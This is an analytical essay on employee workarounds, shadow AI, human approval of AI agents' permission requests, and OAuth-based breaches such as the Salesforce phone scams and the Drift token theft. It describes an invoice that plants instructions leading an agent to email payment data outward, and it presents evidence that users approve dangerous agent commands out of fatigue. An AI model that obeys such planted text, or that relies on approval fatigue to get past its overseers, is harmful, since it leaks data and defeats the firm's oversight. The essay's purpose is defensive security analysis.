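The theory's weakness is that nobody can tell how big the budget is until someone stops complying, so almost any lapse can be explained as exceeding it. A more specific version predicts that adding one burdensome rule will reduce compliance with unrelated rules, but 17 interviews cannot test that. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for not complying with policies, also identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. This makes it more likely that the burden of complying matters, but it again relies on people's accounts of their own motives, and it is easier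 to tell an interviewer that a system was too slow than to admit to not making the effort.

### When researchers watched

Van der Veen and colleagues avoided this problem by observing nurses at work. They studied hospital systems meant to stop patients from getting the wrong medicine. A nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, and the software alerts the nurse if they don't match the prescription. Between 2014 and 2016, three trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording.

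The students recorded nurses giving patients medicine 5,793 times. In 62.7% of these cases, the nurse used at least one workaround. The most common kind was procedural, such as not scanning at all. Other workarounds involved identifying the patient. For example, some patients had no barcoded wristband, so the nurse could not have followed the procedure.

Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. If nurses with the lighter workload used workarounds half the time, that ratio would imply a rate of about 85% among those with the heavier one. However, two of the hospitals averaged five or fewer patients per nurse, two averaged six or more, and all four used different software. Some of the apparent effect of workload may therefore be due to other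 differences between the hospitals.

The time of day is more informative, because each hospital presumably had the same rules in the morning and the evening. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the early morning one. Evidently, how often people bypass a rule can vary a lot even when the rule is equally strict.

In an earlier analysis of the same project, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) also found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when nurses had used workarounds. This doesn't show that the workarounds caused all the additional errors, since a rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to pick up the wrong box.

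But van der Veen and colleagues also cite several studies in which medication errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced barcode systems. If nurses in those hospitals bypassed the system nearly as often as the Dutch nurses did, it was still worth having. Frequent bypassing is a reason to improve a control, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without it.

### Unapproved AI at work

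Unapproved use of AI is now called shadow AI. Prominent statistics on it come from annual studies of data breaches conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. IBM, which sells security products, sponsors, analyses and publishes the studies.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. When asked "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", 20% answered yes, 69% answered no, and 11% were unsure.

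The 20% is the share of organisations that answered yes to this question. The share of employees who use unapproved AI could be far higher. Ponemon interviewed executives, managers and IT staff, who by definition don't know about much of the shadow AI in their organisations. A yes also doesn't establish that shadow AI caused the breach, although IBM's summary attributes the breaches to it. IBM defined shadow AI as the use of AI without the employer's approval or oversight. That covers both an employee who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and one who connects an agent to her mailbox, so the figure doesn't show how common unapproved agents are.

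The next edition covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The shadow AI figure rose from 20% to 43%, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive (2026), a trade publication, also gives 43%, but as a share of security incidents, whereas the 2025 figure was a share of organisations. The two percentages may therefore not be strictly comparable.

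Shadow AI has very likely grown, given how quickly people have taken up AI, but part of the increase could come from organisations looking harder. In 2025, only 37% of the organisations IBM studied had policies for governing AI, and only 34% of that group regularly audited for unapproved AI, which is about one organisation in eight overall. The rest could have had plenty of shadow AI without knowing it, and would probably find some if they started to check. IBM also recruits a different set of organisations each year, although it tries to match their characteristics.

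### What breaches involving shadow AI cost

IBM's headline figure in 2025 was that shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of a breach, but the same report includes a much smaller estimate from a different comparison.

| Groups compared in IBM's 2025 report | Average cost of a breach | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with high use of shadow AI, against those with low use or none | $4.74m against $4.07m | $670,000 |
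| Breaches involving shadow AI, against all breaches | $4.63m against $4.44m | About $200,000 |
| Breaches involving shadow AI, against those involving an incident on an AI model | $4.63m against $4.46m | $170,000 |
| Organisations with a severe shortage of security skills, against those with a slight shortage or none | $5.22m against $3.65m | $1.57m |

The $670,000 is a difference between kinds of organisation that may also differ in ways other than their use of AI. For example, an organisation with too few skilled security staff may be slow to approve AI tools, which encourages people to use unapproved ones, and also slow to contain a breach. Its breaches would then cost more even if shadow AI had nothing to do with them. IBM analysed 30 factors but considered each one in isolation, so its results can't separate these explanations.

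Another IBM comparison suggests that the lack of approval may matter less than the AI itself. Shadow AI was associated with a $200,321 increase in the cost of a breach, and "adoption of AI tools" with an increase of $193,511. The second category may include some unapproved tools, so this isn't a clean comparison of approved with unapproved AI, but a difference of about $7,000 is weak evidence that approval makes AI much safer.

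By 2026, the average cost of a breach involving shadow AI had risen to $5.39 million, according to Baker Donelson, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The overall average includes the shadow AI breaches, so the gap between those and other breaches is wider than $400,000. If shadow AI breaches made up 43% of the sample, the gap would be about $700,000. The association between shadow AI and breach cost therefore seems to have become stronger, but it has the same problems of interpretation.

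The most serious limitation is that every organisation in the study had suffered a breach. Without unbreached organisations for comparison, the data can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, which is what a firm deciding whether to block it would most want to know. Investigators may also examine expensive breaches more thoroughly, and so be more likely to find shadow AI in them. IBM acknowledged in 2025 that its sampling was not scientific, that margins of error could not be applied, and that omitted variables might explain some results.

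The evidence on limiting access to AI, whether approved or not, is somewhat better. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% apparently did not. We would expect a gap like this if access controls prevented some breaches. But people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to conclude that its controls weren't proper, so hindsight may account for part of the gap. The article also advertises IBM's data security products.

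### Does blocking cause bypass?

Interviews in several companies and direct observation in hospitals provide strong evidence that employees work around restrictions. Employees said they had work to do and the official way was slow or impossible, which makes sense. Some of them would probably have followed the rules if that had been easier.

None of these studies shows whether looser rules would reduce the total amount of bypassing. Kirlappos and colleagues studied a single company, as did van Acken and colleagues. The Dutch company let people install software fairly freely and still had a lot of shadow IT, so technical freedom doesn't eliminate it. A company with locked computers might have had more or less. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that hard technical restrictions may stop employees from developing their own practices, but they expect the restrictions to cause resentment.

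Counting shadow IT would be a poor way to settle the matter, because the count depends on what the organisation has approved. A firm could eliminate shadow IT by approving everything, and the finance employee's invoices would still go to the same outside service. Approval can bring benefits, since administrators can monitor a tool they know about and negotiate how its vendor handles data. But the firm would have to do these things to benefit, and the fall in shadow IT wouldn't show whether it had.

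A better test would measure exposure or harm. A firm could relax its rules on AI tools in randomly chosen departments and leave them unchanged in the others. It could then compare how much confidential information reached outside services, approved or not, in each group, and how many incidents followed. Relaxing the rules might reduce secret use but increase total use enough to cause more leaks.

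The studies better support removing particular causes of workarounds, many of which have little to do with how strict the rules are. The new team member who waited four months needed a faster decision. Patients without barcodes needed wristbands. Some of the Dutch employees needed to know that an approval process existed and to believe that their requests might be approved. An organisation can make all of these changes without allowing anyone to do more.

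Blocking should also work better where employees have no substitute. The finance employee's firm controls access to its ledger, so if it refuses to give an agent a credential, she can't easily get one elsewhere. The firm has less control over what happens to invoices she can already read. If it blocks the agent she wants without offering another, she may use an outside service whose terms nobody at the firm has seen. She would have less reason to do that if she had an approved agent with access only to the invoice folder.

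## What people do when the choice is left to them

If the finance employee could set her agent's permissions herself, she wouldn't have to wait for an administrator and would have less reason to work around the rules. Whether the firm would be safer depends on how she responds to the agent's requests for permission. Suppose it requests permission to email a list of recent payments to an address it found in an invoice. Her answer can protect the firm only if she notices what the request would allow and understands what could follow. She also has to be able to refuse without giving up the whole task, and the consequences of a mistake have to be serious enough for her that checking seems worth the trouble.

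If any of these conditions fails, the others hardly matter. When someone clicks "Allow" without reading the request, the vendor's clear wording makes no difference. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) used a similar model from research on warnings, in which a person has to pay attention to a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it before it can change what they do. The researchers tested phone users on attention and understanding, but didn't study belief or motivation because most people had already failed the earlier tests.

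### Permissions on phones

In 2011, Google did not review Android apps and relied on permissions to warn people about risky ones. Before installing an app, users saw a list of what it would be allowed to use, drawn from 134 possible permissions. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. That autumn, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through adverts inside apps. They also interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps on their own phones.

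In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the 25 people in the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Survey respondents each saw three permission warnings, chosen at random from 11, and had to say what each would let an app do. Only 3% answered all three correctly. The questions were demanding because they tested distinctions such as the one between reading calendar entries and changing them. Even the researchers were wrong about one question, discovering after they wrote it that any app could view and edit the phone's photos without asking for permission.

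A minority did much better. A fifth of the people in the laboratory knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and a fifth could describe a particular time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect everyone else by writing reviews. That could work for apps, because many people consider installing the same one. It would work less well for an agent's requests. A careful employee can warn colleagues about a bad agent, but a request to send a particular list of payments to a particular address may appear only once, to one person.

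From version 6.0, Android let people grant or refuse permissions one at a time, and apps began to ask for a permission when they needed it. A request for the camera makes more sense to someone who has just pressed a button to take a photo. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) studied the decisions of 1,719 people in 10 countries and regions. Participants used the researchers' own app for 30 days and gave some of their reasons as they decided. They were more likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected, so many of them must have been paying at least some attention.

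Surprise makes people more careful, but an attacker can avoid surprising them. If an invoice tells the agent to send "supporting documents" to the supplier's auditor, the agent's request for permission may look like a normal part of the job. Agents also ask for permission far more often than phones do. A phone can save someone's decision about whether an app may use the camera, but an agent may need dozens of different decisions in an afternoon.

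### What Claude Code users approve

The largest dataset on how people answer agents' requests for permission comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It does much of its work by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. These commands can do almost anything the user can, from listing the files in a folder to deleting them all. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands that the user hadn't already allowed.

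Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any command that starts Python. Such a rule is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because the agent can write a Python program for any task and then run it.

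Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point either turned off permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Letting users choose permissions gives them the discretion to do this.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who never read any would approve 100%. Real users refused 3%, far more than the 0.1% that would be dangerous in this example, so most of their refusals were probably of harmless commands they thought unnecessary or mistaken. We therefore can't tell from the approval rate whether they would have stopped the dangerous one.

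Anthropic compares this figure with how often users reject the plans that Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work, which was 39%. Users evidently read some of what the agent shows them and are willing to disagree. However, a plan can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as a poor design choice, while a single command is usually just the next step in work the user has already agreed to. We would therefore expect people to reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care. Testing whether people stop dangerous commands required showing them some.

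### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic studied how 1,053 professional testers responded to a dangerous permission request. It hired them through a research company for what was described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

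Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer for Claude Code. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped six, which leaves 137 stopped by both and 110 stopped by neither.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
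| Automatic reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a firm had required both the person and the reviewer to approve each command, they would together have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only six more than the reviewer stopped alone (89.0%), but 800 more than the person stopped alone.

The person added so little partly because the person and the software reviewer tended to miss the same commands. People stopped 15% of the 937 commands that the reviewer also stopped, but only six (5%) of the 116 that it allowed. If the mistakes had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Presumably some dangerous commands were harder for both people and software to recognise.

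The result would be much worse if the automatic reviewer referred each command it flagged to the user, who could let it run anyway. If users answered as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the flagged commands and stop only 137. Real users might look more carefully at a request that the reviewer had flagged, particularly if such requests were rare.

The testers also became less reliable during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) predicts roughly this decline. It argues that an agent that asks its user 500 questions a day may be less safe than one that asks five, because every routine question uses up attention that the user will need for a dangerous one. Its results come from a mathematical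 model rather than from observing people, so Anthropic's figures are useful support.

Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, though. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, testers who hurried may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request and more careless from the start.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to support its decision to make the automatic reviewer the default. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and may have unintentionally chosen the kinds its reviewer recognises best. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

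These are better reasons to doubt the reviewer's 89% than the testers' 13.6%. If the commands were unusually obvious, people should have caught them more easily too. Blocking harmless commands by mistake would be a drawback of using the reviewer, but it wouldn't make the testers any more attentive.

A more important limitation is that the testers weren't guarding their own work. A developer has a strong reason to stop a command that would delete her company's customer database, but a tester in an artificial environment may reasonably assume that nothing important can happen and that her job is to finish the coding task. The study therefore probably underestimates how often people protect things they care about. But real users would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the reviewer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious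 harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared more than twice as often under manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of that gap.

Developers' own accounts suggest that inattention isn't confined to hired testers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included running destructive commands and reading secret files. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

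Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

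People probably overstate their care in surveys like these, and they may not know how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted the fault when a test visibly failed. When nothing visible went wrong, they often missed it while feeling highly confident, typically because they had made only general checks that couldn't have revealed it. They were judging finished code rather than permission requests, but a dangerous request can look just as ordinary as faulty code.

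However, people also supervise agents in ways that approval figures don't capture. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3% said they checked the results afterwards. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval, but also interrupted the agent more. A programmer with a saved copy of her work may reasonably watch and correct the agent instead of approving every step. This would help the finance employee less, because the email may reach the supplier before she checks what the agent has done.

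### When the request is easy to understand

The best results for human approval come from a study with few, plainly worded requests. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each request described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

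In Yan's study, one group of 34 people had to approve every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, could understand all of them, and had reason to stay alert because more than a third were unwarranted. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered most.

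They also measured different things. 30 of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many people would be glad of an assistant that did this unasked, so some of the 40% that got through was help that people wanted. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Even under favourable conditions, asking people about everything let through much that was outside the task.

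Shell commands are harder to put into plain language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in the script, which the request doesn't show. These are all reports of harm, so they don't show how often users approved similar commands without trouble.

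Showing people concretely what an agent has done or would do may help them decide what to allow. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Careful people may simply be more likely to do both, but a person can at least judge a command when shown which files it would delete.

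People are also more careful with some requests than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense if the main danger is that the agent will break something, but it's less useful against leaks, because an agent that can also send email can disclose whatever it reads.

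Sometimes the user understands a request better than any software could. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions. It gives the example of an agent that receives an email asking for the details of a family reunion, where possibly only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. The finance employee may also know things the software doesn't, such as that a supplier changed its name last month, or that its new accounts clerk really does write from a different address.

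They tested six designs in three scenarios and found that users' input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding. No design did best in all three scenarios. The users' responses were simulated in three sets, so the results depend on how realistic these were. The system is better suited to comparing designs under assumed behaviour than to discovering how people behave. Still, the results are a good reason not to conclude from Anthropic's study that people have nothing to contribute. Software can often recognise a dangerous shell command, but it may have no way of knowing who belongs to the family.

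### Room to refuse

In 2011, an Android user who disliked one permission had to do without the app. Agents usually improve on this by letting people refuse a single action, but the choices are often still crude. A typical request lets the user allow the action once or allow the tool always. An employee who wants the agent to search one folder has to choose between approving each search and letting it search everywhere.

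Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 people who used agents how they handled permission requests. Only three read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. Li and colleagues then tried out a system called ConLeash, which offers lasting permissions with narrower limits. For example, when an agent wants to search for a price list, the user can let it search the sales folder from then on. After that, the system asks about searches only when they are outside that folder.

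Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary choices. The permissions were narrow, so they didn't open up everything the tool could reach, and 41.9% of tool calls went ahead without a question. The researchers were testing their own system on only 16 people and a few set tasks. The study shows that people will accept a narrower permission if it is as easy to choose as a broad one, but it doesn't establish that they would refuse when the agent later asked for more.

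A user who refuses an action can also find that she has to refuse it again in another form. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may mean that she never wants it deleted, but the agent may take her to mean that it should try another command. If she has to refuse several versions of the same thing, giving in becomes the easier choice.

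Some products offer less choice than they appear to. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents and found that users who had let Anthropic's Cowork agent read or delete files in a folder couldn't withdraw that permission from the session within the app. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT uses in its agent mode, and it opened Gmail without asking.

Yan asked a second group of 35 people to set rules before the simulated day began, when they could decide calmly instead of in the middle of a task. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who had approved every action individually.

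The main reason was that they left most of the decisions until later. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had personally approved 133. The approval rate was higher partly because anyone who chose "never" for private information didn't see those requests. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total includes everything that "never" blocked automatically.

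Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. Participants felt equally in control under every arrangement, so a firm couldn't discover the difference by asking employees whether they were happy with their settings.

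A third group of 44 people had an automatic reviewer, which approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The users looked harder at referred actions than Anthropic's testers looked at dangerous commands, but they still approved those seven actions 46.1% of the time. They may not have known that a referral was a reason for suspicion, because the request described the action without recommending an answer.

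Other researchers have tried to spare people the questions by learning from their earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences people's decisions about an agent's access to data and built an assistant to predict those decisions. This could work well when the earlier answers reflect what people want, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and an assistant trained on approvals given without thought would learn to approve things nobody had considered.

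### Who bears the loss

People might check more carefully if they expected to suffer for a mistake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they were more careful about permissions at work than on personal projects, where mistakes presumably matter less. Many also said there were things they would never allow, including access to sensitive data (61.7%) and access to email or other personal information (58.9%). An agent that checks invoices needs both, so these people would either not use one or allow more than they said they would.

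Other survey results make it doubtful that high stakes or awareness of the risks is enough to make people review an agent's actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that the 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the rest, for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

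Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also have more requests to approve, which could explain the association. It remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they couldn't adjust for other factors, such as how many requests each person faced. The safest conclusion is that telling employees about past incidents may not be enough to make them read the requests.

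None of these studies varied who would bear the consequences of a mistake, so personal stakes are the least tested of the four conditions. Organisations have particular reason to worry about them. In the finance employee's case, a leaked payment list would mostly harm the firm and its suppliers, but she has to do the checking every time the agent stops to ask. Beautement and colleagues found that employees weigh the burdens and benefits to themselves of following other security rules, so she could take her job seriously and still check less than the firm would want. The same conflict arises before the agent has done any work, when she decides on an OAuth consent screen whether to connect it to her mailbox, because most of the mail concerns other people.

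## Connecting outside applications under employee consent and under administrator approval

Employees have long connected outside applications to their work accounts. A scheduling service might read an employee's calendar, or a sales tool might copy her emails into a customer database. These applications are the closest precedent for agents, because they too act on company data with access that someone at the company delegated to them. They usually get that access through OAuth, as many agents do. The main difference is that an ordinary application follows steps its vendor wrote in advance.

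In 2025, criminals stole company data through malicious applications that they had persuaded employees to connect. Attackers also stole the credentials of a legitimate application that hundreds of companies had connected. That same year, Salesforce and Microsoft both moved some decisions about connecting applications from ordinary employees to administrators.

### How an employee connects an application

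Without OAuth, an employee who wanted an outside service to read her mail would have to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The service would have to store the password and could do everything the password allowed. She could cut the service off only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other service using it. Anyone who broke into one of those services would get the password and all the data it protected.

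OAuth gives the service its own credential. Suppose the finance employee wants to connect an invoice-checking service to her mailbox. The service sends her browser to a sign-in server that the mail system trusts, with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading her mail. She signs in there, so the service never sees her password, and the server shows her a consent screen describing the scopes. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the service with a temporary code, which the service exchanges directly with the server for an access token. The service sends this token with each request for messages, and the mail system checks the token before releasing them.

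An access token has a limited scope and lifetime. Many expire within hours, but the server can issue a refresh token, which the service uses to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. A connection she made in January for one afternoon's work may therefore still be open in August.

The employee or an administrator can usually revoke an outside application's access in the account's settings. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) also standardised a way for the application to tell the authorisation server that it no longer needs a token. The server can then cancel other tokens from the same consent. Revocation stops further access, but it can't recover anything already copied.

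Hardt defines a resource owner as anyone capable of granting access to the resource, which is a much looser test than being responsible for it. The finance employee passes the test for her whole mailbox because the server accepts her consent. If the firm wants an administrator to decide, it has to make the server refuse her consent.

### Callers who posed as IT support

Salesforce sells online databases in which companies keep customer records. Its Data Loader application imports and exports those records in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how criminals used a fake version of Data Loader. They phoned employees, claimed to be from IT support, and guided them to Salesforce's page for connecting applications. The employee typed in a code there, which linked the company's database to a copy of Data Loader that the criminals controlled. Some copies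 were named "My Ticket Portal" to fit the IT support story.

The codes belong to a version of OAuth called the device flow, which is meant for devices that are awkward to sign in on, such as televisions. The device displays a code, and its owner types it into a web page on her phone or computer. In ordinary OAuth, an employee starts from the service she wants to connect and returns to it afterwards. An employee using the device flow can't easily check which device a code came from, so a stranger can give her one over the phone.

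In every case Google observed, the criminals manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's software. Multi-factor authentication offered limited protection, because an employee who believed the caller would complete that step too. It can confirm her identity, but it doesn't check whether the application she is approving is what she thinks it is.

The losses depended partly on how quickly somebody noticed the intrusion. In one case, the criminals had retrieved about 10% of the data when the company detected them and revoked their access. In another, they ran small test queries and then extracted entire tables. Some victims received no extortion demand until months later. Google itself lost business names and contact details from one of its Salesforce databases in June.

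Google had identified around 20 organisations targeted by the campaign by June 2025, according to Particle.news' *Voice phishing campaign uses fake Salesforce Data Loader*. That was an early count, and by August Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, was listing Adidas, Chanel and Workday among the reported targets.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that such calls exploit "gaps in individual users' cybersecurity awareness". Those gaps are a reason not to let the security of a company's customer records depend on each user's awareness. Salesforce had already warned customers about these calls in March, and people kept falling for them.

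Besides exploiting employee consent, the criminals asked people for passwords and login codes, and used stolen credentials to get into other systems, such as Microsoft 365. Google doesn't say how many of the people who connected the fake application had administrative powers. Salesforce's warning, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), mentioned callers targeting outside support workers as well as customers' own employees. If only administrators can approve applications, callers have fewer people to deceive, but deceiving one of them can do more damage.

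### What Salesforce changed

In August 2025, Salesforce announced that most users would soon be unable to connect applications their company hadn't installed. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains the rule, which took effect from early September. If an employee typed in a caller's code, Salesforce would now refuse the connection unless she had special permission or an administrator had already installed the application.

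People who had already authorised an uninstalled application could keep using it, unless it relied on the device flow. This exception avoided disrupting their work but left earlier mistakes in place until an administrator found and blocked them. Salesforce presumably excluded the device flow because the callers had used it.

Two permissions let a user bypass the restriction. "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps" lets her connect uninstalled applications on her own authority. "Use Any API Client" also lets her connect applications that administrators have blocked. Salesforce advised administrators to grant both sparingly and said everyday users don't need them.

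However, the makers of connected applications have a reason to suggest otherwise. Surfe's *Troubleshoot* page, written for users of a sales tool who can no longer connect it themselves, recommends asking an administrator to install it for the whole company. If the administrator doesn't want to, the page suggests asking for the "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps" permission. Granting it lets that person again connect other uninstalled applications, including one that a caller recommends, though the administrator may think she is approving one tool for one person.

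She could avoid this by installing the tool and choosing a setting that lets only approved groups of users connect to it. Salesforce recommends that setting, but it takes slightly more work, and an administrator with many requests to answer may not bother.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other systems, including their Salesforce databases, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

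Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used these tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce databases between August 8 and 18.

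The attackers gave Salesforce valid tokens for connections that its customers had chosen to make, so no customer's employee had to answer a call or click on anything during the theft. The attackers then searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems, which meant a company could lose more than the data Drift had been able to read.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). The true number of victims could fall between these figures or be higher. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and others may have lost data but had no obligation to announce it.

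Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. They could do this for every customer at once because the connections all ran through one application. But on August 28, investigators found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attackers couldn't use those tokens to reach other accounts at the same companies, because the tokens covered only accounts that somebody had connected to Drift.

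The security company Sophos (2025) also used Drift but hadn't connected it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. According to the same statement, Secureworks had shut down its Drift connections in April, four months before the theft.

Restricting where tokens worked could also have helped. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses. The attackers connected from other addresses, some belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses, it would have rejected those connections. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* includes a related protection that ties a token to the software that received it. Neither method would reliably stop an intruder who could send requests from inside the supplier's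 systems.

Salesforce temporarily disabled all of Salesloft's connections to its databases. This also disrupted customers of Salesloft's separate sales product, where investigators found no evidence of data theft. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

### Whether administrators had approved Drift

The evidence only partly supports treating the Drift theft as a failure of central approval. After revoking the tokens, Salesloft asked "Drift admins" to reconnect by logging in with their own Salesforce credentials and authorising the connection. A tutorial from Guideflow, which makes software for creating such guides, shows the person setting up Drift in Salesforce selecting "Install for Admins Only". It therefore seems likely that people with some administrative role, rather than ordinary employees, made most of the connections.

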